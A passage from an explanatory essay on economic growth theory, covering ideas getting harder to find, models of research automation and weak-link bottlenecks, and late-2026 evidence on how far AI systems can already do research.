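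Jones suggests that the regional estimates may be too high because an area that gains people can also draw business away from other areas without adding to the national total. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with his accounting, in which ideas added about 1 percentage point a year to growth. A γ of 0.7 to 1.3 would then mean that research effort grew only 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year, but the available measures show it growing at least twice as fast.

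Those measures leave out a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. But an undercount changes γ only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the rest. If the number of entrepreneurs grew more slowly than the number of scientists, total research effort grew more slowly than the statistics show, and γ is higher than one third. Nobody has good enough data to tell how fast the missing research grew.

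A higher γ would not prevent economic growth from slowing if the UN's population projections are right. At 0.4 percent population growth, even the regional estimates of γ imply long-run economic growth of only 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year. If the population then declines, economic growth falls toward zero regardless of γ.

Another objection is that growth need not stagnate just because ideas get harder to find. Ideas have presumably been getting harder to find throughout history, yet growth sped up over the millennia and then held steady for about 150 years. People also got better at finding ideas, and growth can continue as long as they keep improving fast enough. A positive β is therefore not enough to explain slow growth. This does not undermine Jones's projection, in which growth slows because research effort grows more slowly.

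Better institutions or better tools might also improve the search for ideas, without extra researchers. Jones's equations leave out institutions, which could certainly matter. Tools improved enormously during the twentieth century, from electron microscopes to the internet, but research productivity still fell steeply. The estimates of β already include whatever help those tools gave. To prevent the slowdown, new tools would have to improve research much faster than the old ones did, so whether growth slows depends heavily on AI.

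## What changes if AI systems do the research

The projected slowdown depends on the assumption that research effort can grow only as fast as the number of researchers. If AI systems can do the same work, research effort can grow as fast as companies can build and run computers. How much this would speed up economic growth depends on how much of the work machines can take over, in research and in the rest of the economy.

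### Why automating research alone adds little

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Suppose machines do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and people do the rest. Research effort then grows at a weighted average of the growth in machines and the growth in researchers. If the economy spends a fixed share of its output on machines, their number grows as fast as output, which is the growth of ideas plus the growth of the population, n. With λ and σ set to 1, idea growth is steady when

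α × (growth of A + n) + (1 − α) × n = β × growth of A, or growth of A = n/(β − α).

With β at 3 and population growth at 1 percent, ideas grow 0.33 percent a year without automation and 0.5 percent a year if machines do all the research. The gain is small because people still make everything else, including the machines. Output and the number of research machines can then grow only 1.5 percent a year.

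Automating part of production loosens this limit, because more machines produce more output, which can be used to build more machines. If τ is the machines' share of production tasks, ideas grow at the rate n/(β − α/(1 − τ)), and income per person grows 1/(1 − τ) times as fast as ideas.

| Machines' share of research tasks | Machines' share of production tasks | Idea growth | Growth of income per person |
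|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| All | None | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All | One third | 0.67% | 1% |
| All | Half | 1% | 2% |
| All | Two thirds or more | Accelerates without limit | Accelerates without limit |

The equations ignore the tasks that machines already do, so the table shows a pattern and isn't a forecast.

If machines do everything, the population drops out of both equations. Machines then multiply faster as ideas accumulate, and more machines find ideas faster. The growth rate of ideas becomes proportional to the stock of ideas, whatever the value of β, and income becomes infinite within a finite number of years. Actual incomes cannot be infinite, so the result means that growth would speed up until something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, limited it.

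### How fast AI research effort could grow

The model above ties the number of research machines to the growth of the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, instead project the growth of AI research effort from trends in AI. They measure this effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. If current trends last until AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, they expect AI research effort to keep growing at least 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year.

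The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. A company that used both gains only to run more copies of the same model could run about 25 times as many after a year (10 × 2.5).

For the first trend, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare prices per million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 when it came out in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with better test scores cost about $0.04. For the second trend, they mainly use the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

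Newer data suggest that costs are falling somewhat faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which would raise the 25 to about 33. The rate varies a lot between tests. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months.

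MacAskill and Moorhouse's theoretical argument for the tenfold figure is shakier. They say that doubling the effective computing power used to train models roughly halves the cost of running them, but one of the estimates in their footnote implies that halving the cost takes four times as much computing power. On that estimate, running costs would fall only about threefold a year, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year. That is still far faster than the human workforce grows.

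A bigger problem is that the figure of 25 counts copies of an AI model and leaves out what each copy can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that growth models of this kind measure research in a single unit of efficiency, which blurs the difference between doing the same tasks more cheaply and being able to do new ones. If an AI model cannot run a clinical trial, running 25 times as many copies of it does not change that. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that 25 is an underestimate, because companies can also use the gains to run smarter models. They may be right, but the price data do not measure how much smarter those models would be.

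### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about 600 times today's research effort. They use Charles Jones's idea production function, with λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and normal idea growth of 1.25 percent a year. Research effort must first jump 21.5-fold to make discovery ten times as fast (21.5^0.75 ≈ 10). It must then grow 40 percent a year instead of the usual 4 percent, because ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. After ten years, effort is about 620 times its starting level.

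With β at 3, λ at 1 and normal idea growth of 1 percent, the answer is about 380. A century of 1 percent growth multiplies the stock of ideas by e, or about 2.72. If effort rises smoothly at a rate g, fitting that into a decade requires

(e^(10g) − 1)/g = (e^3 − 1)/(3 × 0.01) ≈ 636,

so g is about 0.59, and effort grows 81 percent a year.

The 600-fold and 380-fold increases in effort are less similar than they look, because the 600-fold figure depends on the jump at the start. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values and a smooth rise, effort has to grow about 2,700-fold. The whole difference between 380 and 2,700 comes from λ, which accounts for how duplicated work makes a large increase in effort less useful.

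Their conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the correction. A 2,700-fold increase over ten years works out to 2.2-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used for training stops growing, but AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress. If β is lower than Jones thinks, the required increase is smaller. With β and λ both at 1, a century of progress takes only about 75 times the effort.

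All these calculations assume that AI can do everything researchers do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that research also needs experiments, equipment and physical work, some of which cannot be sped up. To allow for this, it raises the research effort required tenfold, to 10,000 times the effort. It argues that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that mathematics or computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine were delayed.

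These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but a millionfold increase in thinking does not shorten a three-year experiment that nothing can replace. Using a fixed tenfold allowance therefore means assuming much of what is in dispute.

### Weak links

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that are all necessary, because the ones done worst limit total output. In 1986, for example, a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, however good its other parts were. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of economic growth around this idea.

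The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, written here as ε (epsilon), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Aghion and his co-authors' simple case uses an elasticity of 1, at which enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, at which every task is essential. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, total output would rise by a factor of

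(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε)).

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all paid work and a third of GDP. Output then rises by 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the same figure from Charles Jones's published essay.

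*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

The 19 percent figure depends heavily on the elasticity, rising to 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle, though many could move to the remaining tasks, and it leaves out new ideas the AI finds.

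### The simulations

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, new ideas improve both machines and people, but machines improve faster. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Research is paid for out of total output, so automating any part of the economy speeds up research too. β is 3 and λ is 1, as before.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in American private business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

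In the second scenario, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth is above 6 percent a year by 2030 and close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, income stays finite and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

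Those results come from the March 2026 version. In a talk that May, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones presented updated simulations. The slow case barely changed, but growth in the fast case reached 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the year growth reaches that rate.

In the simulations, weak links delay the growth explosion by about 40 years, even with computer-like progress everywhere. This delay is more useful than the simulated dates, which should not be taken literally. The fast simulation in the March version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, whereas American GDP grew 2.4 percent in 2025, even before adjusting for population growth, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

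### When population stops mattering

Jones and Tonetti derive a long-run growth rate for the case in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite gets there:

growth of income per person = Φn/(1 − Φ).

Φ (phi) is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research spending rises 1 percent. It resembles γ, except that higher income now pays for more research. Population growth of n first adds Φn to income growth. The extra income funds research that adds another Φ²n, then Φ³n, and so on. If Φ is below 1, these additions get smaller and sum to the formula above. Growth still depends on the population and fades to zero if the population is constant. If Φ is above 1, each addition is larger than the last, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

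The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95 and the fast one 2.06. With 1 percent population growth, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches this rate so slowly that the effect is barely visible this century. The long-run rate is also very sensitive to Φ. A value of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and any value above 1 would give explosive growth.

The data behind Φ are not precise enough to show whether it is above or below 1. To estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation had gone half as fast as they estimated, their approximation would put Φ at about 0.6 and long-run growth at only 1.3 percent.

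### Bottlenecks within research

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) applies the weak-links argument to research. AI's effect in any field depends on what share of the research tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

He sees grounds for optimism about creativity. A scientist can master only a small and shrinking part of what is known, and papers tend to have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work, a penalty that has grown since the 1970s. An AI system trained on the literature of every field can combine ideas that no single person knows. Google DeepMind's GNoME, for example, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were known before. But finding a promising material or the shape of a protein is often only the start of a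 project. Someone still has to make the material, test it and turn it into something useful.

Under the weak-links formula, AI would have to take over nearly all research to produce a century of progress in a decade, which requires the equivalent of a 380-fold increase in research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely good AI would have to take over 99.7 percent of research, measured by cost, or 95 percent if displaced researchers can all move to the remaining tasks. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the required share is 98.4 percent even if they all move. Automating half of research would at most quadruple its speed at an elasticity of 0.5 and not quite triple it at 0.3.

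For a very large acceleration, automating the last few percent of tasks matters more than how many copies of an AI system a company can run. Automating them may not take long, however. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

### Is the assumed automation too slow?

Bayesian Investor accepts much of the weak-links model but rejects its pace of automation, about 2 percent of tasks a year. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, such as rewiring old buildings or looking after confused patients at night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The elasticity would then hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like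 energy.

The disagreement is more about dates than economics, because growth also becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines can do everything. Jones cites self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since their first big success, in a 2005 desert race. The example is a fair warning that physical work can take a long time to automate, but the systems of 2005 could learn only one task. The evidence for the 2030 forecast is also weak, since it consists mainly of tests of cognitive work and promising demonstrations of robot dexterity.

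Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of the model. In the model, new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern, but firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate process for AI improving AI, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow quickly. All three omissions probably make the simulated acceleration too slow, though nobody can say by how much without building a model that includes what is missing. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than modelling them.

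Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts also disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. The experts quoted by Marginal Revolution predicted annual GDP growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, even when asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030.

### If the bottleneck lies after the research

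Fort and colleagues find that firms get as many patents from their research as ever. The think tank EIG concludes from this in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that other forces are holding growth back, such as ideas spreading more slowly between firms, fewer start-ups, and large companies using political connections to keep out competitors. If so, many more ideas from AI might do little for the economy.

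This goes further than Fort's evidence, in which a firm's growth still rises with its stock of patents as much as before. A drag that affects all firms equally lowers growth without making an additional idea less valuable. EIG's conclusion holds mainly if the drag is that ideas spread slowly between firms, because a discovery that stays inside one company adds little to national income. AI might also help ideas spread, by making it easier for lagging firms to copy the leaders.

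### AI doing research in late 2026

Recent evidence on how far AI can replace researchers comes mostly from AI research itself and from mathematics, where experiments are cheap or unnecessary.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

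With λ at 1, the idea production function implies that the pace of progress roughly doubles when AI contributes as much research effort as the human staff. If AI research effort then grew 25-fold in a year, progress should speed up about another 13-fold, or sevenfold with λ at 0.75, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A much smaller speedup would be good evidence of weak links.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments, a part of research that many people expected to remain human. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result supports MacAskill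 and Moorhouse's claim that AI can get more out of scarce experiments, at least when the experiments run on computers.

Research in mathematics has already accelerated sharply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, compared with four in the best earlier year, which is 16 times the old record rate. Famous problems are an unusual sample because they are clearly stated and a proof settles them without experiments, but they were also the problems on which people had already spent the most effort.

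Results were much less favourable when Epoch AI tested models on complete pieces of work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

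Epoch AI's tasks are a small sample from one organisation, but they are closer to ordinary research than a famous conjecture is. The models did worst where nobody had specified what a good answer would look like. This suggests that the weak links now lie in such work, which makes up a large part of most research projects.
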